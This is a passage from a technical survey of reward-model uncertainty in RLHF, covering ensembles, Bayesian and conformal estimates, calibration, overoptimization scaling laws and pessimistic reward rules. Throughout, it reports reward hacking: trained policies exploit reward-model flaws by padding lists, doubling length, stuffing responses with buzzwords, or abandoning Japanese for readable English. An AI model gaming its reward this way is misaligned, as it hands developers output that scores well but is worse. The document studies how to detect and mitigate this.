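A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring by the number of members, so it usually has few of them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that five members give a poor estimate of the variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical relative error is √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71% for five and 32% for 20. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Some ensembles save compute by sharing one frozen language model and training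 several small networks on top of it, or several low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model. Their members have more in common than those of a full ensemble.

Dropout requires only one trained model. It randomly switches off part of the network, normally just during training. If the developer leaves it on and scores the same response 20 times, the standard deviation of the scores is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If dropout acts only on the input to the last layer, the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, have to run only once. But the standard deviation also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

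According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between two predictions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect dropout has the same weakness.

### Aligning the scores

An ensemble's spread can also be too large for a trivial reason. Since Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores, separately trained models can differ by a constant on each prompt. Here three models score two pairs, each from a different prompt:

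| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 2.0 | 7.1 | −3.1 | 5.1 |
| B, as trained | 1.0 | 6.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| C, as trained | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| D, as trained | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A, after centering each pair on zero | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C, after centering each pair on zero | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

All three models put A about 1 point ahead of B, but they disagree completely about C and D. Yet judged by the raw scores, A looks five times as uncertain as C. A developer who took the lowest raw score as a cautious estimate would be relying on Model 3 alone for both A and B.

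Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

The penalty pulls the two scores toward opposite sides of zero without restricting the gap between them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, uses the same penalty and notes that developers often overlook it. Developers can also avoid the problem by measuring the spread of the gap between two responses' scores instead of the spread of each score.

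### A distribution over the last layer

Bayesian methods replace the ensemble with a formula. The last layer of a reward model usually computes a weighted sum of features, r = θ · z, where z is the list of features that the language model extracts from the text. Instead of a single best set of weights θ, the method estimates a bell-shaped distribution over all plausible sets, using the Laplace approximation. It first finds the best weights, then measures how quickly the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from them. In the simplified version that RewardUQ tests, this gives

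H = λI + sum over comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

uncertainty of a score = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how strongly the method favors small weights before it has seen any data.

For example, suppose a reward model uses two features, whether an answer gives an example and whether it cites case law, and that in 100 comparisons the answers differed by 1 in the first feature and never in the second. With λ = 1, the uncertainty about a difference in examples is 1/√101, or about 0.1. The uncertainty about a difference in case law is still 1, because the comparisons provided no evidence about the weight on that feature.

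Scores also need to be aligned when estimating uncertainty. For example, if two answers to a question both cite case law and only one gives an example, each score may have an uncertainty of about 1, while the uncertainty of their difference is only 0.1, because the untested effect of citing case law is common to both scores and cancels out. RewardUQ calculates bounds on preference probabilities from a separate interval for each score, so its bounds are wider than necessary in such cases.

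This method needs one pass through the language model and one matrix multiplication, so it takes far less compute than an ensemble. It captures epistemic uncertainty about the last layer only, so if the language model gives an unfamiliar response the same features as a familiar one, the formula gives them the same uncertainty. Developers can also apply the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, which covers more of the model but takes more compute.

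### Predicting a range of ratings

Other reward models, such as those trained with distributional preference learning, output a range of scores directly. This requires little extra computation, but the spread captures only aleatoric uncertainty. For an unfamiliar response, the predicted spread is itself an extrapolation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models both aleatoric uncertainty, using random features, and epistemic uncertainty, using random last-layer weights.

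Conformal prediction adjusts predicted ranges so that they contain the true value a chosen share of the time. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to ratings of single responses. With ten bins and a target of 90%, their method works like this:

1. The reward model predicts 11 values that divide a response's possible ratings into ten bins, each with a probability of about 10%. The training loss penalizes errors unequally. For the value that should exceed 90% of ratings, a rating above it costs nine times as much as one equally far below.
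2. For each of, say, 99 held-out responses, the developer finds the narrowest run of one bin, of two neighboring bins and so on, and records the smallest number of bins whose narrowest run contains the actual rating.
3. The developer sorts these numbers and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 8.
4. For a new response, the interval is the narrowest run of eight bins. It might stretch from 3.2 to 3.8 for one response and from 1.5 to 4.5 for another.

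Such intervals contain the actual rating at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the reward model is, provided that the new response is exchangeable with the held-out ones (roughly, that they come from the same source). Coverage for each individual kind of response is harder to guarantee. It holds only as the held-out set grows without limit, and only if the predicted values approach the true ones and each response's ratings have a single peak. The last condition fails when half of raters love a response and half hate it.

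Scoring takes a single pass, but Pan and colleagues hold out 20% of the training data and need numerical ratings, which comparison labels don't supply. The method suits process reward models better, because they estimate whether a partly finished solution will succeed, and developers can check the outcome. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give such estimates a lower limit. In Pan and colleagues' setting, the interval has to cover differences between raters as well as errors in the model, so a wide interval doesn't show which is the cause.

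They tested the method by letting each approach select the half of the test responses about which it was most certain. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain within that half:

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
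| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Earlier conformal method with quantiles | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Pan and colleagues' new method has the highest R² on all three datasets, though it only narrowly beats the best alternative on the first two. R² is hard to compare across methods here because each method selects its own half of the data. On HelpSteer, TorchNaut has a higher R² than the earlier conformal method (0.527 against 0.409) but also a larger average squared error (0.499 against 0.432), because the ratings in its half vary more. The new method's squared errors are better evidence for it, and they are also the smallest on all three datasets. These results don't show how often the intervals contained the rating, and they all come from fixed datasets rather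 than from training a policy.

### How to measure calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice, so people choose a response 70% of the time when the model predicts 70%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and how often people chose the predicted response, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half of the predictions average 80% but are right 70% of the time, and the other half average 60% and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 5%.

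This average can hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts 70% for a set of coding pairs and for an equal number of medical pairs, but the true shares are 90% and 50%. The predictions look perfectly calibrated when pooled. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of pooling can make predictions of whole rankings look calibrated when they are wrong for every group. ECE also doesn't distinguish between the thank-you notes and the legal answers. If a model predicts 50% for 100 unfamiliar pairs, and everyone prefers the first response in 50 of them and the second in the other 50, its ECE is zero even though it can't judge any of them.

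Developers can improve a reward model's calibration without improving its rankings. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a prediction of 73% into 88%, so developers can fit a scaling factor after training to adjust the model's confidence. *WildReward* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76% after fitting two such parameters on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other half. This figure applies to data that resemble the fitting data.

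*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a larger change. Its best model, which outputs a probability for each rating, has an ECE of 5.2% on RewardBench, compared with 26.7% for its baseline. Accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 90.9%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting a distribution. Thies and colleagues found that calibration and accuracy usually go together in the reward models on RewardBench 2. The link was weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, perhaps because a small error can make the whole answer wrong.

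Hahami and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training harms calibration by giving a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. This is a serious problem if a developer keeps only the majority's choice. If each label instead records one randomly selected person's choice, the developer can still estimate what share of the population prefers each response, given enough labels.

### The RewardUQ comparison

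Most studies of reward uncertainty use one method and don't compare it with others. *RewardUQ* tests four under the same conditions:

| Method | What training changes | Versions of the score | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | Two-layer networks on a frozen language model | 20 | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | Low-rank adapters throughout the language model | 8 | 4 billion |
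| Dropout | A language model trained with DPO, which supplies the scores | 20 | 4 billion |
| Bayesian last layer | One layer on a frozen language model | A formula | 32 billion |

The researchers chose settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and also trained on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested every model on RewardBench. Some of the base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models. The others were versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained as reward models on 26 million comparisons.

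Besides accuracy and ECE, they measured how far, on average, the observed share of choices fell outside a model's upper and lower limits. Very wide limits would pass that test, so they ranked methods by a score that rewards justified confidence. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, the ranking score is

(confident and correct) / (T + 0.2F) − (confident and incorrect) / (F + 0.2T).

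Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident in 50 of its correct rankings and five of its mistakes. Its score is 50/84 − 5/36, or 0.46. One more confident mistake would lower the score by as much as 2.3 more confident correct rankings would raise it.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The base model and its size mattered more than the method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when it was already a reward model. With a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they fell behind adapters and dropout, which can adjust the model's features. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

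The methods differed less in calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 10%, although the limits from the ensemble of small networks became much less reliable with the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model.

The ranking score doesn't test whether a method can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. If two responses have equal scores, their intervals overlap no matter how narrow they are, so a well-established tie counts as unconfident, just like a guess. RewardBench marks one response in each pair as correct, so it contains few cases where a confident prediction of 50% would be right.

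### Responses unlike the training data

All of these measurements need labels, and during RLHF the policy produces responses that nobody has labeled. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, imitated such a change by translating test data for an early reward model from English into French, Spanish and German. They assumed that people's preferences between summaries would survive translation:

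| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. When words were instead inserted, deleted and replaced at random, moderate changes to the responses made the model overconfident, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. With heavy changes, its confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on the original text. Good calibration on gibberish is therefore no evidence of good calibration on slightly unusual responses, which a policy is more likely to write than gibberish.

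A developer could try to detect unfamiliar responses directly. LeVine and colleagues used a formula based on the sizes of the two scores. Given a random English example and a random one with translated responses, it identified the translated one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But adding a constant to both scores changes the formula's result, and Bradley-Terry training does not determine that constant. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a response's internal features lie from those of responses the model produced before reinforcement learning. A large distance indicates that a response is unfamiliar, but its score may still be correct.

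The guarantee for conformal intervals has the same limitation. Pan and colleagues draw their held-out responses from the training data and acknowledge that a severe distribution shift during policy training could make the intervals unreliable. To check whether the intervals still hold, a developer would have to collect human ratings of the policy's latest responses and repeat this as the policy changes.

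## Using uncertainty to restrain training

Checks with human raters catch a reward model's errors only after training has begun to exploit them. A developer can also use uncertainty during training by giving a high score less weight when little evidence supports it.

### Why the highest scores are often too high

Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error of the same size. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its score is on average 2.5 points above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 points above the mean. The other half of the apparent gain is error, because choosing the highest score tends to favor responses whose quality the reward model overestimates.

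In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula for this case:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. The formula never turns negative, so errors like these waste some of the search without making the result worse. Quality falls only if the search reaches responses whose errors are much larger than usual.

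For example, suppose that a reward model scores responses perfectly, except that one in 1,000 gets a very high score regardless of its quality. A developer who keeps the top-scoring response would get:

| Responses generated | Chance that at least one is badly overrated | Average quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

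This reward model scores 99.9% of random responses correctly, but a thorough enough search for the response it scores highest does no better than picking one at random.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this pattern. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons that the gold model had labeled. They then optimized responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

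They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: d · (a − c · d),

reinforcement learning: d · (a − c · log d),

where a and c are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2c) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

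Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also note that a gold model can't reveal human annotators' mistakes, so the curves leave out one source of overoptimization.

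*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the possible gain is limited by

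gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. A small K keeps the policy too close to its starting point to gain much. A small M limits the gain because M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and in this model they provide no information about any others. The formula suggests letting K grow only as fast as log(pM).

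Real reward models do generalize from one response to another, so Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The fits for √log M and log M are too close to tell which is better, but either implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, but not human labels or actual policy training.

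The limit on the gain applies to every method of using the comparisons, including cautious ones. So in this model, caution can keep a policy near its peak but can't make up for missing data.

### Lowering uncertain scores

The simplest cautious rule uses the lowest score in an ensemble, so a response gets a high reward only if every member scores it highly. Another rule takes the average score and subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation or variance, so that a single low score has less influence.

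Hahami and colleagues derive a more general rule by imagining an opponent who makes the reward worse than the developer expects. Let p be the developer's probability distribution for the reward of one response. The opponent may replace it with any other distribution Q, but pays a cost for moving away from p:

effective reward = min over Q of [average reward under Q + b · KL(Q ‖ p)].

The robustness parameter b sets this cost, so a smaller b allows worse cases. If p is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the opponent does best by sliding the whole curve down without changing its width. Sliding it by h points costs b · h²/(2s²), which gives a total of

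μ − h + b · h²/(2s²).

This is lowest at h = s²/b, and putting that value back in gives

effective reward = μ − s²/(2b).

The penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation, which can reverse a ranking. With b = 1:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic reward, μ − s²/2 | Optimistic reward, μ + s²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 3.125 |
| Response B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.555 | 1.645 |

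A has the higher mean, but B has the higher pessimistic reward for any b below 2.7.

For distributions of any shape, the effective reward is −b · log(average of exp(−r/b)). It approaches the plain average as b grows and the lowest possible score as b shrinks, so it includes both of the older rules as extreme cases. Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1:

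| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Average | 1.40 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.14 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 |
| General formula, b = 1 | 0.43 |
| General formula, b = 0.1 | −0.84 |
| Bell-curve formula, b = 1 | 0.60 |
| Bell-curve formula, b = 0.1 | −6.60 |

The last figure is far below every prediction from the ten models. The bell-curve formula fails here because the scores form two clusters and b is small. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, which provide too little data to estimate the distribution's shape.

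Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting b equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty, so that developers wouldn't have to tune b. But they acknowledge that the two parameters serve different purposes. With β = 0.1, the penalty on response A would be 11.25 points, so a developer who loosened the KL penalty to let the policy learn more would also make the policy far more cautious. They report no experiments that would show whether this works.

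### When uncertainty raises the reward

The optimistic column in the table comes from averaging after the reward is exponentiated. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by exp(r/β). If β = 1 and a response's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the two possible multipliers are 1 and 7.39. Their average is 4.19, which is the multiplier for a reward of 1.43. This is higher than the average reward of 1 because the exponential function rises more steeply at higher rewards. In general, averaging the multipliers gives an effective reward of β · log(average of exp(r/β)), which equals μ + s²/(2β) if the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s.

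Hahami and colleagues obtain this formula by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertain reward. A developer who wants to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty should use the mean, because a policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward of each response.

Uncertainty by itself therefore doesn't justify a penalty. If the mean scores already accounted for everything the developer knew, including the tendency of extreme scores to be wrong, the option with the highest mean would on average be no worse than predicted. A penalty is useful because an ensemble's average score usually doesn't account for that tendency, and the penalty roughly corrects for it.

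### The ensemble experiments of 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested pessimism in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and the gold model had 7 billion parameters. Some experiments also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

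With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, neither using the ensemble's lowest score nor penalizing variance led to any overoptimization. Using the plain average led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

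Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human labels. In a summarization test, they used a larger reward model to compare the best of 64 responses with the original policy's output. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked about as well as the pessimistic rules or better.

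During reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. Judging the responses with a different language model, which had not learned from the same human labels, revealed more overoptimization. A judge that shares training data with the reward model can therefore make a policy look better than it is.

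The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of responses contained lists, and the rate was similar for preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses contained lists. In the summary task, the average length doubled. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

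A disagreement penalty offers almost no protection against errors that the reward models share. If five reward models all overrate a response by about 3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bell-curve formula with b = 1 subtracts only 0.02 points. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result for averaged ensembles. Adding members removes their independent errors, but the trained policy then converges to the policy that is best under their shared bias.

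The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favors no particular kind of response. Human annotators may all tend to prefer long or confidently worded responses, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn that preference.

### Policy training in 2026

Recent work has produced more methods than tests of whether pessimism helps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports one of the clearer results. As optimization moved further from the starting policy, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores diverged from the gold scores, while the Bayesian model's scores kept tracking them. On a difficult benchmark, the correlation between score and length also fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But the new model also splits each score into a few non-negative factors, so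 the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from representing uncertainty.

Pan and colleagues propose a way to use their prediction intervals in GRPO, which rewards responses for scoring above their group's average. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip and the policy writes four responses. A good, concise one scores 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so standard GRPO gives the long response an advantage of +1.66 and the concise one −0.15, which would make the policy less likely to write the concise one.

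Their method treats the width of each interval as a measure of noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the group's variance to estimate the real variation in quality, V, and multiplies each response's advantage by

V / (V + noise variance of that response).

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long response and 1 for each of the others. The long response's advantage then falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the concise response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22. The concise response's advantage stays negative because the method still compares every score with the ordinary average, which the long response has inflated. The method can therefore weaken a misleading update but can't reverse it. Leaving the uncertain response out of the average would fix this example, since the concise response would then be above average.

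The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but none of its experiments trains a policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the problem in the example more directly, with a training method that takes into account how robust the sign of each advantage is.

Other methods add caution elsewhere in the process. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to DPO. It trains several policies on different parts of the data and takes the lowest reward that any of them implies for a response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* shows that its penalty on unfamiliar internal features amounts to pessimism about the directions in which the reward model is least certain. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026)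 instead uses the policy's internal states to update the reward model during training. In its case study, a reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and a policy could exploit this flaw as long as the reward model stayed fixed.

A convincing test of pessimism would train an ensemble of reward models on human labels, then use it to train two policies, one on the ensemble's average reward and the other on that average with an uncertainty penalty. People, rather than another reward model, would then compare the two policies at equal KL divergence.

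### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers can also use uncertainty to choose which labels to buy. In the Bayesian last layer described earlier, the uncertainty about the effect of giving an example was 0.1 after 100 relevant comparisons, while the uncertainty about the effect of citing case law was 1 because there had been no relevant comparisons. One more comparison about examples would reduce the uncertainty about their effect by less than 1%, but one comparison about case law would reduce that uncertainty from 1 to 0.71.

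Selecting which pairs to label saves more labels when informative pairs are rarer. By the same formula, bringing the uncertainty about case law down to 0.1 takes 99 comparisons in which only one answer cites it. If one pair in 20 is like this, a developer who labels pairs at random needs about 1,980 labels, while one who selects only these pairs needs 99. This 95% reduction is an ideal case because it assumes that the model already represents the relevant feature and that only one feature matters.

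Some methods select pairs with nearly equal scores instead. This takes less computation because it needs no separate estimate of uncertainty, but it would waste labels on pairs like the two thank-you notes. A better rule would choose pairs to which plausible reward models assign different preference probabilities.

*RewardUQ* lists several studies that use uncertainty to choose comparisons and presents lower labeling costs as one of the main reasons to estimate it. However, it did not measure how many labels its four methods would save, so a method that ranks well on its benchmark may still choose poor comparisons.

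Even a large saving in labels may barely improve the final policy. If the law proposed by Aouad and colleagues holds, cutting the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 150,000 lowers √log M by only 3%, so the main benefit would be the money saved. The law might underestimate the benefit of targeted collection, though, because the theory assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs without knowing the responses' quality.

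### Cautious training and curious labeling

When a response's reward is uncertain, it can make sense to give the response a low reward in training but a high priority for labeling. With b = 1, response A had a pessimistic reward of 0.875, so training should favor B. But A could plausibly be much better than B, since adding one standard deviation to each mean gives 3.5 for A and 1.9 for B. A developer looking for better responses should therefore show A to annotators.

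These choices are compatible because a mistake in labeling does less harm than a mistake in training. If A turns out to be bad when it is labeled, the developer has spent about a dollar and learned something. If training rewards A before anyone has checked it, the policy may produce thousands of similar responses while no one is correcting the score.

Suppose new labels reduce A's standard deviation to 0.3, which nearly eliminates the penalty for uncertainty. If A's mean stays at 2.0, its pessimistic reward rises to 1.955, and training can favor it over B. If its mean falls to 0.5, its pessimistic reward falls to 0.455, and the developer has avoided a mistake.

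Pessimism without exploration could also keep the reward model uncertain. A pessimistic policy rarely writes responses like A. If the developer collects labels only on what the policy writes, the uncertainty about A never shrinks, and the policy continues to avoid it even if people would have loved it. The developer therefore needs another source of responses to label, such as an earlier policy or one that seeks out uncertain responses and is never deployed to users.

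Gao and colleagues estimate how much repeated labeling could help. If a developer splits reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, their formula predicts an extra gold score of c · d · log k. They did not test their assumptions that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds.

Disagreement among reward models doesn't reveal errors that they all share. If every model in an ensemble overrates lists, the models disagree little about them, so training doesn't penalize lists and the labeling system doesn't select them for review. To find such errors, a developer has to spend part of the labeling budget on randomly chosen responses from the current policy, including ones on which the reward models agree.

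## Adding several rewards together

Random checks can reveal that a reward model overrates lists, but it is seldom possible to tell why from the labels used to train it. When annotators decide which of two responses is better overall, they weigh helpfulness, accuracy, safety and brevity, but nobody records how much weight they give each. If two annotators disagree, the labels don't show whether one cares more about accuracy or missed an error.

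### Labels for each attribute

Developers can instead ask about each quality separately. NVIDIA did this for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of 37,120 responses with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same attributes. Wang, Dong and colleagues then trained a reward model with five outputs, one per attribute, to predict the ratings. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these predictions have a fixed scale, so developers can compare them across prompts.

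Attribute labels show which qualities correlate with overall helpfulness, but not how much people care about each. In HelpSteer2, the correlation with helpfulness was 0.94 for correctness, 0.50 for coherence and 0.06 for verbosity. The correlation for coherence had been 0.63 in the 2023 dataset. Wang and colleagues think it fell because the newer responses came from stronger models and were almost all coherent, which left little variation to affect the ratings. Annotators presumably cared about coherence as much as before.

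NVIDIA later returned to overall judgments. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons in which annotators rated their overall preference from −3 to 3 and explained it in 10 to 50 words. The best reward model trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, up from a previous best of about 70%. A strong reward model therefore doesn't require attribute ratings, although the new dataset was also larger and used more specialized annotators.

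*RLBFF* (2025), also from NVIDIA, recovers some of the detail from written feedback. It turns comments into yes-or-no judgments, such as "yes" for accurate information and "no" for readable code, and trains a reward model to predict whether a response meets a principle. Users can choose the principle. Like DeepSeek's rubrics, this avoids a fixed list of attributes, but a policy update still needs one number for each response.

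### The weighted sum

Developers usually get that number from a weighted sum:

R(y) = w₁ · r₁(y) + w₂ · r₂(y) + … + wₖ · rₖ(y),

where rᵢ(y) is the score of response y on objective i and wᵢ is the weight on that objective. Turning several rewards into one number is known as scalarization. For the HelpSteer2 reward model, the researchers used

0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence.

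They chose these weights because this combination best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, so a benchmark determined how much correctness counted relative to coherence. Helpfulness and correctness ratings almost always rose and fell together, so other weights on those two would probably have worked about as well.

The choice matters more when objectives conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on one objective at a time, which amounts to giving the other a weight of zero:

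| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Share of responses that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.3 | 1.8 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.5 | −11.8 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.2 | 13.1 | 99% |

Most developers want something in between, but the weights they set may not have the effect they expect.

### Rewards on different scales

GRPO turns each response's total reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

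σᵢ / σ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of wᵢ · rᵢ and σ that of the total. If two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward almost completely determines what the policy learns.

The researchers saw this when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

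Their remedy is to normalize each reward within the group before adding them. GPT-4o mini judged the resulting Japanese translations against those of the original Llama model:

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO on the plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Each reward normalized first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

The win rates warrant some caution. A Qwen model trained with separate normalization won 89% of the time even though neither score rose by more than 0.01, so the judge must have been responding to something the scores didn't measure.

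A better reward can also achieve much of what separate normalization does. When Llama translated into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs in languages other than Chinese from 15% to 69%, while separate normalization lowered it to 6%. Adding a penalty for using the wrong language lowered GRPO's share to 1%. With that penalty, the win rates were 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for separate normalization.

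### What separate normalization changes

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same approach at NVIDIA, then rescale the combined advantages across the whole training batch. Separate normalization does more than correct for scale. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a math problem and gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer:

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage if the total is normalized | Advantage if each reward is normalized |
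|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

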